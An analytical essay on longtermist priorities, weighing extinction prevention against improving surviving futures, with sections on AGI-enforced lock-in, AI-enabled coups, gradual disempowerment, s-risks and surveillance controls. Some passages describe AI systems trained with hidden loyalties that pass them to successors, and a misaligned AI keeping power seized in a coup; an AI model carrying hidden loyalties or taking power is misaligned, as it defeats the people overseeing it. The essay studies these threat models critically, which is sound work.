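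Whether valorium is exceptional depends on how it compares with what future people are likely to make on purpose. The fact that nearly all arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't show that it is. As MacAskill and Assadi point out, General Motors makes cars even though nearly all arrangements of matter are not cars.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences might be vastly better than the rest. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible followed by nearly ten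 years of feeling neutral. If the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times better than the best moments of your life, the three days would contain more value. Most people would probably choose the ten years, or at least hesitate.

Human intuitions are weak evidence about what other minds could feel. Evolution gave us more capacity for agony than for joy, perhaps because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much that quickly. Minds without that history might have peaks of joy as extreme as our worst pain. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best uses are so exceptional, which seems right.

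### Divided resources and divided opinions

Dichotomy could fail even if valorium exists, because different groups may control different parts of the future. If people who want to produce valorium settle 30 per cent of the available star systems and everyone else produces things of little value, the future would have about 30 per cent of the best possible value. Other divisions could give 10 or 60 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi add that individuals may similarly split their wealth between selfish spending and moral causes. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would improve the future slightly, without preventing any existential catastrophe.

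The argument is strongest when there are only a few groups. If thousands of independent groups each settled their own territory, their successes and failures would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same middling value. Nobody could change that average much, and the main task would again be to avoid extinction before the territory was divided. But the groups would not be fully independent if one rule bound them all, such as the constitution of a world government, and that rule could raise or lower the average.

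MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks Dichotomy is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is false, futures are spread evenly between worthless and excellent. She then spreads half of her total probability across that whole range, including the middle, so she can't plan as though *L* were always near 0 or 1.

They acknowledge that this is too quick. If the best futures would be enormously better under Dichotomy, then Dichotomy could dominate her calculations even if she thought it unlikely. Views on which valorium is a thousand times better than everything else seem to raise the stakes this way, at least on some methods of comparing value between moral theories.

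But the same reasoning favours even more extreme views. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent chance to valorium being a thousand times better than other uses. It would be odd to give less than a hundredth of that, 0.1 per cent, to its being a hundred thousand times better. The second view then contributes at least as much to her calculation as the first, since 0.1 per cent of 100,000 equals 10 per cent of 1,000. Still more extreme views each add at least as much again, so the total grows without limit. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the St Petersburg game, a hypothetical lottery with an infinite average payout. This unlimited growth suggests that something is wrong with the method, although there is no agreement on a better one.

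Together, these arguments make strict Dichotomy hard to believe. A future with several centres of power could easily turn out mediocre, and people today might be able to influence some of the choices that would make it mediocre. The arguments don't show how often a moderate permanent loss would happen or whether early choices last, although MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

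### Whether Maxipok survives as a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi tested a demanding version of Maxipok that is more exact than Bostrom's own. In their version, whenever the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that does nearly the most good overall must also do nearly the most to reduce existential risk. They suggest thresholds of 90 per cent of the maximum for overall good and 88 per cent for risk reduction.

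In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to their work on the grounds that a heuristic can't be true or false. Any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, so he thinks it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people might adopt. Seeing a doctor about chest pain is a good rule even though the cause is often indigestion. Likewise, one imagined case of a world government doesn't show that Maxipok usually misleads people. Cotton-Barratt has argued elsewhere that other heuristics may work better, so he wasn't defending Maxipok as the only guide anyone needs.

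Cotton-Barratt also found strict Dichotomy implausible and doubted that Bostrom had believed it. He preferred a weaker version, which considers things that could be locked in, would predictably affect the future's value and would move us away from the best outcomes. It holds that most of these would leave worlds less than 10 per cent as good as they would have been, and losses that large would themselves be existential catastrophes. He stressed the word "most" and accepted that a universe split equally between good and bad civilisations would be an exception.

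This weaker claim strongly supports Maxipok but gives very little support to a campaign focused only on extinction. If most harmful lock-ins destroy over 90 per cent of the future's value, people who follow Maxipok have to treat them as almost as bad as extinction. A measure with a one in ten chance of causing such a lock-in has an *L* of at least 9 per cent. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent should therefore support the measure only if it brings that risk below about 12 per cent.

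Cotton-Barratt's remaining objection is practical. To give up Maxipok, he would want guidelines for finding something better, and proof that better actions exist doesn't provide them. MacAskill and Assadi do suggest a replacement. They want people to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Their suggested actions include:

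- writing reauthorisation clauses into major treaties
- temporarily banning the settlement of space
- spreading power among the institutions that govern advanced AI
- encouraging moral reflection before anyone makes an irreversible decision

Cotton-Barratt thinks they haven't shown that people who pursued this list would do better, on average, than people who followed Maxipok. He is right, and this matters a lot to a donor or a student choosing a career, but less to a government that already has a draft treaty. Suppose the treaty would leave an extinction risk of 5 per cent and an expected loss of 5 per cent, and that adding a reauthorisation clause would raise the risk to 5.5 per cent because the treaty might lapse too early. By the break-even test, the clause is worth adding if it brings the expected loss below about 4.5 per cent. These estimates would be rough, but a strict follower of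 Maxipok would reject the clause without making them, unless the loss it prevented counted as an existential catastrophe.

### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), published a few months before the paper on Maxipok, makes a more general case for improving the futures in which people survive. MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

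In MacAskill's example, we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and if we do, the future is expected to be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views. They give the future an overall expected value of 8 per cent of the best feasible. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the expected value of the future if we survive from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

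The ratio is very sensitive to these estimates. Forethought's supplement to the series gives values from 1.9, if the chance of surviving is 65 per cent and of flourishing 50 per cent, to 9,801, if the chances are 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Improving quality has more room to do good whenever the figure for surviving is higher than the figure for flourishing. With flourishing at 10 per cent, preventing catastrophe offers the larger gain only if the risk of catastrophe is above 90 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that it is, at least if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods.

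What counts as surviving also matters. MacAskill includes permanent disempowerment, such as a takeover by misaligned AI, among the catastrophes. But Forethought counts a future as near zero only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100 per cent is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A dictatorship worth 1 per cent on this scale would count as surviving, though in Bostrom's terms it would surely be an existential catastrophe. Some of the 72 points would therefore come from preventing disasters that Maxipok already covers.

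The low figure for flourishing depends on a very high standard. MacAskill thinks the gap between today's world and a common-sense utopia might be tiny compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible future. Someone who thinks that utopia is nearly as good as a future can be might put flourishing at 80 per cent. If she also put surviving at 80 per cent, the two problems would be the same size. The argument over whether goodness has a ceiling therefore matters here too, although it is not enough to defend Dichotomy.

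Forethought adds that the worlds at greatest risk of catastrophe may be the least worth saving. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. Expected flourishing is then 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. Its expected flourishing is only 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the earlier figure.

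That calculation assumes that preventing the catastrophe leaves the world as badly run as before. Governments that prevented it by agreeing on a limit to AI and keeping to it might also become better at cooperating on other things. But if they prevented it by giving one authority power over everyone, flourishing might fall below even 1.9 per cent.

### Whether anyone can make a surviving future better

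A large problem isn't a good cause if nobody can do anything about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is comparable in priority to preventing catastrophe. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that improving future value is significantly less tractable than reducing existential risk because long-term trajectories are complex, we lack evidence about how to influence them, and reliable interventions are hard to identify.

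There are practical reasons to agree with him. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research. Deciding what rights digital minds should have, or who may own distant star systems, requires laws and often international agreements. These questions may also arise so late that early work on them proves irrelevant. Forethought acknowledges all this and adds that a new field can take years to produce anything useful, by which time somebody might already have built a superintelligence.

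On the other hand, few people are working on these problems, so the first efforts might achieve a lot. Forethought expects extinction to attract more attention as people learn about it, since most people don't want to die. The United States government estimates that Americans would pay around $10 million to prevent one death. By that measure, the country should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe killing everyone in it by a tenth of a percentage point. There is no similar estimate of what people would pay for a fair division of other solar systems. But the fear of death also helps extinction campaigners, because warning people about something they already fear is easier than persuading them to care about something new.

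Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel out. It also estimates that the flourishing problem is around 100 times larger in scale. Taken literally, these figures would make flourishing about 100 times the better cause, but in its supplement Forethought concludes only that it is "at least in the same ballpark". That caution is sensible, because an error in the tractability guess could erase the whole advantage. The best evidence for optimism about tractability is that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, even to people at Forethought, and has since become an established field.

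In March 2025 the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* asked users whether it was better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. Participants disagreed about what the question meant. In the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, one participant classed nearly all AI risk under improving the futures where "we" survive, "even if all the humans die", reasoning that an AI that replaced humanity would still be intelligent life originating from Earth. Most people who sign a warning about extinction would not expect "survival" to include that outcome.

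Another user, jackva, objected to holding the debate at all, writing in *jackva's quick takes* that few interventions predictably do one of these things without the other, and that weighing extinction against other losses in public would alienate potential allies. The first point is largely true of AI policy, where a treaty that stops a dangerous training run also affects who holds power afterwards. But that makes the comparison harder to avoid, because two treaties can reduce extinction risk equally and leave very different people in charge.

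## How a bad future could become permanent, and how bad it could be

Who holds power after a treaty matters to the far future only if that power can last that long. Every tyranny in history has either fallen or is still fairly young, so people who worry about lock-in have to explain why a future tyranny might last.

### Why tyrannies have ended

Rulers have long wanted to make their victories permanent. William MacAskill gives several examples in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), including Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. But less than two centuries later, the Reformation split the Church and ended its monopoly. Advanced AI might remove each of the ordinary causes that have usually ended tyrannies.

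| What ended the regime | Example | What might prevent it in future |
|---|---|---|
| The leader died | Spain became a democracy after Franco's death in 1975 | A leader who doesn't age, or an AI that keeps his aims |
| Officials or soldiers changed sides | Romania's army turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Machines that do their work and never desert |
| A rival invaded | Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979 | A single world power, or technology that strongly favours defenders |
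| Ideas changed | Many Soviet officials stopped believing in their system in the 1980s | Control over what later generations want and believe |

Desertion may be the most important threat to a dictatorship that AI could remove. A dictator can't guard every prison or collect every tax himself, so he depends on people who could refuse. Machines that did their jobs would end that dependence.

### How AI could keep a regime in place

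*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest argument that AI makes lock-in possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. The paper argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those goals "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

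Finnveden and his co-authors say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people couldn't have predicted beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. Society can still change after a lock-in. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world with the help of superintelligence, its government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still settle a lot about the far future.

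MacAskill restates the argument as a plan for a government that already dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever:

1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal robots.
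3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that newer versions, which learn and change as they work, still have the original goals.

The plan is meant to solve a problem with written constitutions, which leave later judges to guess what the founders would have thought about new cases. MacAskill compares consulting the reloaded AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

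Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose a government keeps three copies of a file, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of losing a particular bit between checks. If the copies fail independently and each bit is restored to the value most copies have, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a million. With five copies it falls to about one in a hundred million. However, the same checks would also preserve any mistake in the original, including slightly wrong goals if training gave the AGI those.

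The plan would also fail at its first step if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. But a ban long enough for researchers to learn how to align an AGI would also give a dictator time to learn.

A bad future could become permanent if the people in it never changed. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI that closely imitated him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime could also outlast its founder by choosing what its citizens want. If most future minds are AI systems, their makers will be able to select their preferences, and parents or governments might eventually do the same for children. Such a dictatorship wouldn't need to spy on anyone, because nobody would ever rebel. Ordinary people might also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot could edit his mind so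 that no evidence could shake his faith, and social pressure might push others to do the same to prove their loyalty.

If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever settles it first can keep it, though nobody knows whether the best possible weapons will favour defenders. If settlers own whatever they reach first, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would end up with almost everything, while an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress, since the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Even within the solar system, a country or company that captured a billion times the solar energy reaching Earth could outgrow its rivals without fighting them, according to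 Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*.

A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is fairly sure of holding power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the last and the government had a 10 per cent chance of falling in each, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 periods, or more than 10 million years. If the risk also halved each period, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. By contrast, a regime with a constant 1 per cent risk each year would have an even chance of falling within 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk below about one in 1.4 million.

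### Seizing power with AI

A small group might seize a government and worry about permanence afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could weaken an old protection against this, which is that plotters need many people to help them or at least not resist. They worry about:

- a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him
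- a developer who trains hidden loyalties into systems that others, including armed forces, then rely on
- a few people who have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons

Hidden loyalties are especially worrying if AI systems help build their successors, because one generation could pass the loyalty to the next. An army might then inspect its newest robots and still not learn who introduced the loyalty.

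An attempted human coup could lead to an AI takeover, according to a commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. The commenter therefore expected coup attempts to occur mostly in futures where nobody would otherwise have taken over, rather than in ones where an AI would have. If that is right, someone who cares only about extinction still has a strong reason to prevent coups. The commenter acknowledged that AI systems handing the country over to the plotters would be some evidence that alignment was working.

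### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control of their societies without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Nobody has to design the economy to serve someone who wants a coffee. She can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has earned money too.

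Kulveit and his co-authors fear that AI will weaken this link. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs will have less reason to learn skills, which gives employers more reason to buy machines. A state that gets its money from taxes on AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens happy. Companies that gain from the change could speed it up by spending their new wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. Oppressive systems of the past still depended on people and collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but a system that relied on AI instead might survive without meeting them.

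Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people today direct 90 units of spending in an economy of 100, and later direct 180 units in an economy of 10,000. They are twice as rich but direct less than 2 per cent of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford to live. The process could therefore end in extinction, although it might go on for a long time without killing anyone.

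People as a whole could lose influence even if no AI rebelled and each system did what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and his co-authors think that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They also say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. But the case for permanence is weaker than in a dictatorship. Losing the power to strike makes it harder for people to recover their influence, but a legislature that still controlled the machines could tax their owners and change the rules. The process becomes irreversible only if people lose that political control too.

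### A future that almost nobody wanted

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main example is agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming, without anyone deciding that the world should farm.

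Competition could have a lasting effect in two ways. If technological progress eventually stops, whatever practices are most competitive at that point could remain so indefinitely. Competition could also change what the winners want, so that once they are free to choose, they choose something their ancestors would have hated. Digital minds that people can copy and modify might evolve quickly to work harder, either because they enjoy work more or because they fear failure more. Bostrom suggests an extreme case in which they might stop being conscious altogether because consciousness didn't help them compete. In space, settlers who spent resources only on reproducing and claiming more territory might gradually outcompete those who also spent them on other things.

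Rich countries today keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, which makes this seem unlikely. Assadi argues that they can do so because wealth has grown faster than population, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out practices poorly suited to it. These conditions are unusual, and neither has to last.

He thinks a world government, strong coordination among rivals, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. Someone who believes it would be inevitable without at least one of these can calculate a lower bound on its probability:

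*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If she gives these 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the lower bound is 21 per cent. If she also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people go extinct or lose control to AI first, the bound falls to about 17 per cent. These figures are invented, and Assadi doesn't offer his own. The bound also holds only if the assumption behind it is true, and weaker coordination might be enough to block the worst practices, as the international agreement on ozone-destroying chemicals did.

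The remedies can also be dangerous. A world government could stop harmful competition, but Assadi warns that it would also raise the risk of global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more secure. Spreading power among many rivals makes a single dictator less likely but leaves them competing, so changing how centralized power is can't alone prevent every kind of lock-in.

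### Whether the effects would wash out

Many people who care about the far future have focused on extinction because they think the effects of almost everything else will fade. Empires fall, laws change, and nobody can trace how a decision made today will affect people in a million years. Extinction seems to be an exception because it can't be reversed.

To answer this objection, Forethought needs an event that could have gone differently, and whose effects would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is. MacAskill accepts these conditions, but replies that past instability doesn't show that instability will continue. A roulette ball bounces unpredictably before it settles into a slot. Death, rebellion and new technology have kept societies changing, and people may soon be able to control all three.

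That makes a permanent lock-in possible, but sceptics can fairly ask how likely it is. Somebody has to build AGI, align it, gain enough power to use it, want to make that power permanent, and avoid losing it by accident. If each step had an even chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 per cent. Holden Karnofsky, a leading supporter of the idea, has himself admitted that the evidence is thin. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

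Fixed goals may also be less stable than they look. Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and digital citizens later learn to copy themselves. The original AGI could be asked whether each copy gets a vote, but its makers may never have settled the question, and its answer might depend on how the question is worded. New evidence could cause similar trouble for a regime devoted to a god that its scientists later decide doesn't exist. These problems make it harder to predict what a regime will want in a million years, but they don't show that it will become kinder or easier to remove. They are therefore a stronger objection to plans for locking in a good future than to fears of a bad one.

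MacAskill also argues that extinction is less exceptional than it seems, because another species or aliens might eventually take our place. If each has roughly even odds of doing so, there is only about a 25 per cent chance that our part of the cosmos stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as our descendants, preventing human extinction is worth about 75 per cent less to the far future than it first appears. This calculation ignores the benefit of saving everyone now alive.

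People who campaign against AI have more trouble than others in claiming that nobody can predict the quality of far-future civilisations. An AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own, so the cosmos wouldn't be empty. To call this a long-term disaster, campaigners have to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about the far future. If they can compare humans with AI, they may also be able to compare a world led by a democracy with one led by a dictator, although the differences between human societies might be smaller.

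MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is his own view, and he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen. Most of the uncertainty would remain on his estimate, so someone can take lock-in seriously and still think that people can change the future.

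### From mediocre to worse than extinction

In a mediocre future, people could be free, healthy and rich while most of the cosmos went to projects of little value because of an early mistake about who should own it. Relative disempowerment could lead to a similar outcome. Whether this counts as a disaster depends mostly on how much better the future could have been.

Critics of extinction-focused advocacy often speak of permanent dictatorship as a single outcome, but its value could vary enormously. Nearly everyone can agree that a regime that rules unwilling people through fear is bad. But if the rulers designed a population that sincerely loved them, a philosopher who cares only about happiness might rate that future above a free but anxious one, while someone who values autonomy might think it was worse than rule by fear.

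How bad a dictatorship would be also depends on the dictator's character. MacAskill thinks people who seize power over the world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely to do terrible things such as torturing enemies for entertainment. A sole ruler also never has to defend his moral views to anyone who disagrees.

The worst futures contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. Researchers call the risk of such an outcome a risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk. Tobias Baumann, who studies these risks, separates suffering that arises as a side effect from suffering that somebody inflicts on purpose. Factory farming is an example of the first kind, because farmers keep billions of chickens in misery without needing to want them to suffer. A civilisation that used digital minds as cheap labour might do the same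 on a vastly larger scale, especially if frightened workers were more productive. Deliberate suffering could come from cruelty or from threats. For example, one group might create minds it could torture in order to extort resources from another. MacAskill treats threats as a separate obstacle to good bargains between groups with different values.

Each of these outcomes could result from more than one of the routes described earlier. A dictator could build a paradise or a torture chamber. Competition could produce joyful workers, terrified ones, or machines that feel nothing. In the last case, there might be a galactic economy with nobody to benefit from it.

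### When survival has a negative value

The possibility of a future worse than extinction can change the value of survival from positive to negative. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, suppose that if people survive, there is:

- an 80 per cent chance of a mediocre future worth 10
- a 19 per cent chance of an oppressive future worth 1
- a 1 per cent chance of a future of extreme suffering worth −*X*

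The average value of survival is then 8 + 0.19 − 0.01*X*. It reaches zero when *X* is 819, so survival would be bad on average if the worst future were more than about eight times as bad as the best one is good.

The table compares two ways of helping. One reduces the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points without changing what the future is like if people survive. The other, with the chance of survival at 80 per cent, halves the chance of the worst future and divides the removed probability proportionally between the mediocre and oppressive ones.

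| Value of the worst future | Average value of survival | Gain from cutting extinction risk by 5 points | Gain from halving the chance of the worst future |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 7.2 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| −819 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| −2,000 | −11.8 | −0.59 | 8.0 |

Whether survival is worth the risk of a very bad future depends on how bad suffering can be compared with how good happiness can be, and people disagree deeply about that. Someone who thinks the best future would be about as good as the worst would be bad will find survival well worth having, but someone who gives much more weight to suffering might not, even if the chance of the worst future were far below 1 per cent.

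Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made the best-known case for optimism in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They find no clear answer in extrapolating from today's world, because the suffering of farmed and wild animals might outweigh the good in human lives. They rely more on what future people will want. Many people care about others' welfare for its own sake, and far fewer want suffering for its own sake, so growing knowledge and power should make things better on balance. They add that avoiding extinction lets people learn more before deciding whether to settle space, and that much of the work that prevents extinction also makes countries more peaceful and better at cooperating.

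The argument about keeping options open is weakest when it matters most. A sadistic dictator won't stop settling space because philosophers tell him the future looks bad, and citizens he designed to be content won't ask him to stop. The argument about good intentions is also weak, because factory farming has grown enormous in societies where most people dislike cruelty. Still, a world where many people can object seems much more likely to correct such harms than one where a single person decides.

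Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion was about extinction from causes other than AI. When AI causes the extinction, the right comparison is often between human survival and whatever the AI would build afterward. Suppose the average future in which humans survive were worth −5, and the average future after an AI killed everyone were worth −10 because the AI created huge numbers of suffering minds. Preventing the takeover would still improve the far future on average. If the AI would instead leave a lifeless universe, worth 0, preventing the takeover would make the far future worse on average.

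Even someone who reached that gloomy estimate would have no good reason to promote extinction. Her figures would be very uncertain, she would be acting against billions of people who want to live, and a failed attempt could easily leave a desperate, violent world that makes terrible futures more likely. Researchers who focus on suffering generally try to reduce the chance of the worst outcomes instead. That work has positive value in every row of the table, so people can support it without agreeing on whether the average future is worth having.

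## Whether the controls needed to prevent extinction would become permanent

A permanent dictatorship has to start somewhere. The critics' second premise is that it could start with an effort to prevent extinction, because governments would gain powers that they never gave up. The argument goes like this:

1. Extinction is so bad that preventing it justifies almost any cost.
2. A single violator anywhere could cause it.
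3. Governments would therefore have to watch everyone, everywhere, for as long as the danger lasted.
4. People who hold such powers tend to keep them after the danger has passed, or to use them for other purposes.

Someone who accepts the first two claims can still doubt the third, because how closely governments have to watch people depends on what is needed to break the rules. Governments don't have to search homes for nuclear reactors, for example, because building one takes materials and facilities that households don't have. Building a superintelligence currently seems to take thousands of specialised chips, so much of the dispute is about how long that will remain true.

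### Caplan's warning about world government

Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork, and warned that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for something worse.

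In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan took some comfort from two regimes that became less brutal, though neither ruled the whole world. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

Caplan's figure is low enough that a treaty could greatly increase the risk of lasting totalitarianism and still be worth having. Spread evenly over a thousand years, his 5 per cent comes to about 0.5 per cent a century. Suppose a treaty halved this century's extinction risk from 10 per cent to 5, but raised the risk of lasting totalitarianism tenfold, from 0.5 per cent to 5. If a totalitarian world is worth nothing, the treaty would reduce the value of survival by about 4.5 per cent. The break-even test used earlier for Maxipok allows a loss of up to about 5.3 per cent, so the treaty would narrowly pass,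 though it would fail if the risk of totalitarianism rose twelvefold.

A treaty is also much more limited than a world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government couldn't escape by moving to another country. Under an AI treaty, people could still move to a country with lower taxes or a freer press. However, if nearly every country joined the treaty, an AI researcher who thought its ban was foolish couldn't escape the ban by moving.

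In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) complained of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophes and argued that anarchy has risks, just as government does. This is true, but it doesn't show which risk is larger, and the answer could differ between technologies.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks the method would soon have become public. Governments might then have banned glass, raided homes and paid informants, and people would still have destroyed many cities. Humanity was lucky that bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

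His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things characterise this condition:

- Police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve their most serious coordination problems.
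- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people alive today. Threatening them with prison wouldn't be enough, so the police would have to stop them beforehand. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that a government could watch the whole world for about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world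 output.

A government might have only days between learning of a vulnerability and needing to stop people from exploiting it. That is too little time to build such a system, so the government would have to build it earlier and leave it partly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledges that it would be risky even if nobody intended to put the system into full use.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and doesn't say whether stronger surveillance would be good overall. He warns, for example, that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. People still often read his paper as a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote,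 though a commenter points out that he discusses its dangers himself. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and worried about relying too much on governance.

Critics of AI controls tend to overlook Bostrom's further argument that a careful surveillance project started in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because it could take the place of a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis. For example, a government that registered AI chips over several years would have time to debate warrants and appeals, which it would probably skip if it registered the chips in the week after an AI killed a million people. But this argument can justify almost any surveillance system, because people can always imagine a worse one.

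The Panopticon is a response to weapons that people can make from ordinary materials. For other threats, Bostrom thinks controlling materials and equipment can work very well. AI is currently closer to the real atomic bomb than to his imagined one made from glass and a battery, so his argument gives little reason to make people wear cameras to prevent superintelligence. It would give much more reason if someone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

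### Licences, and who would hold them

Controls could concentrate power even without constant surveillance. Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He wants to balance defending society with letting society defend itself. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that, judging by history, the people who control a technology are more dangerous than the technology itself.

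Suppose a government licensed five companies to build the most advanced AI. Everyone else would depend on those five, and that dependence would matter more as AI became more powerful. Campaigners who expect AI to become enormously powerful therefore have more reason than most people to worry about licences.

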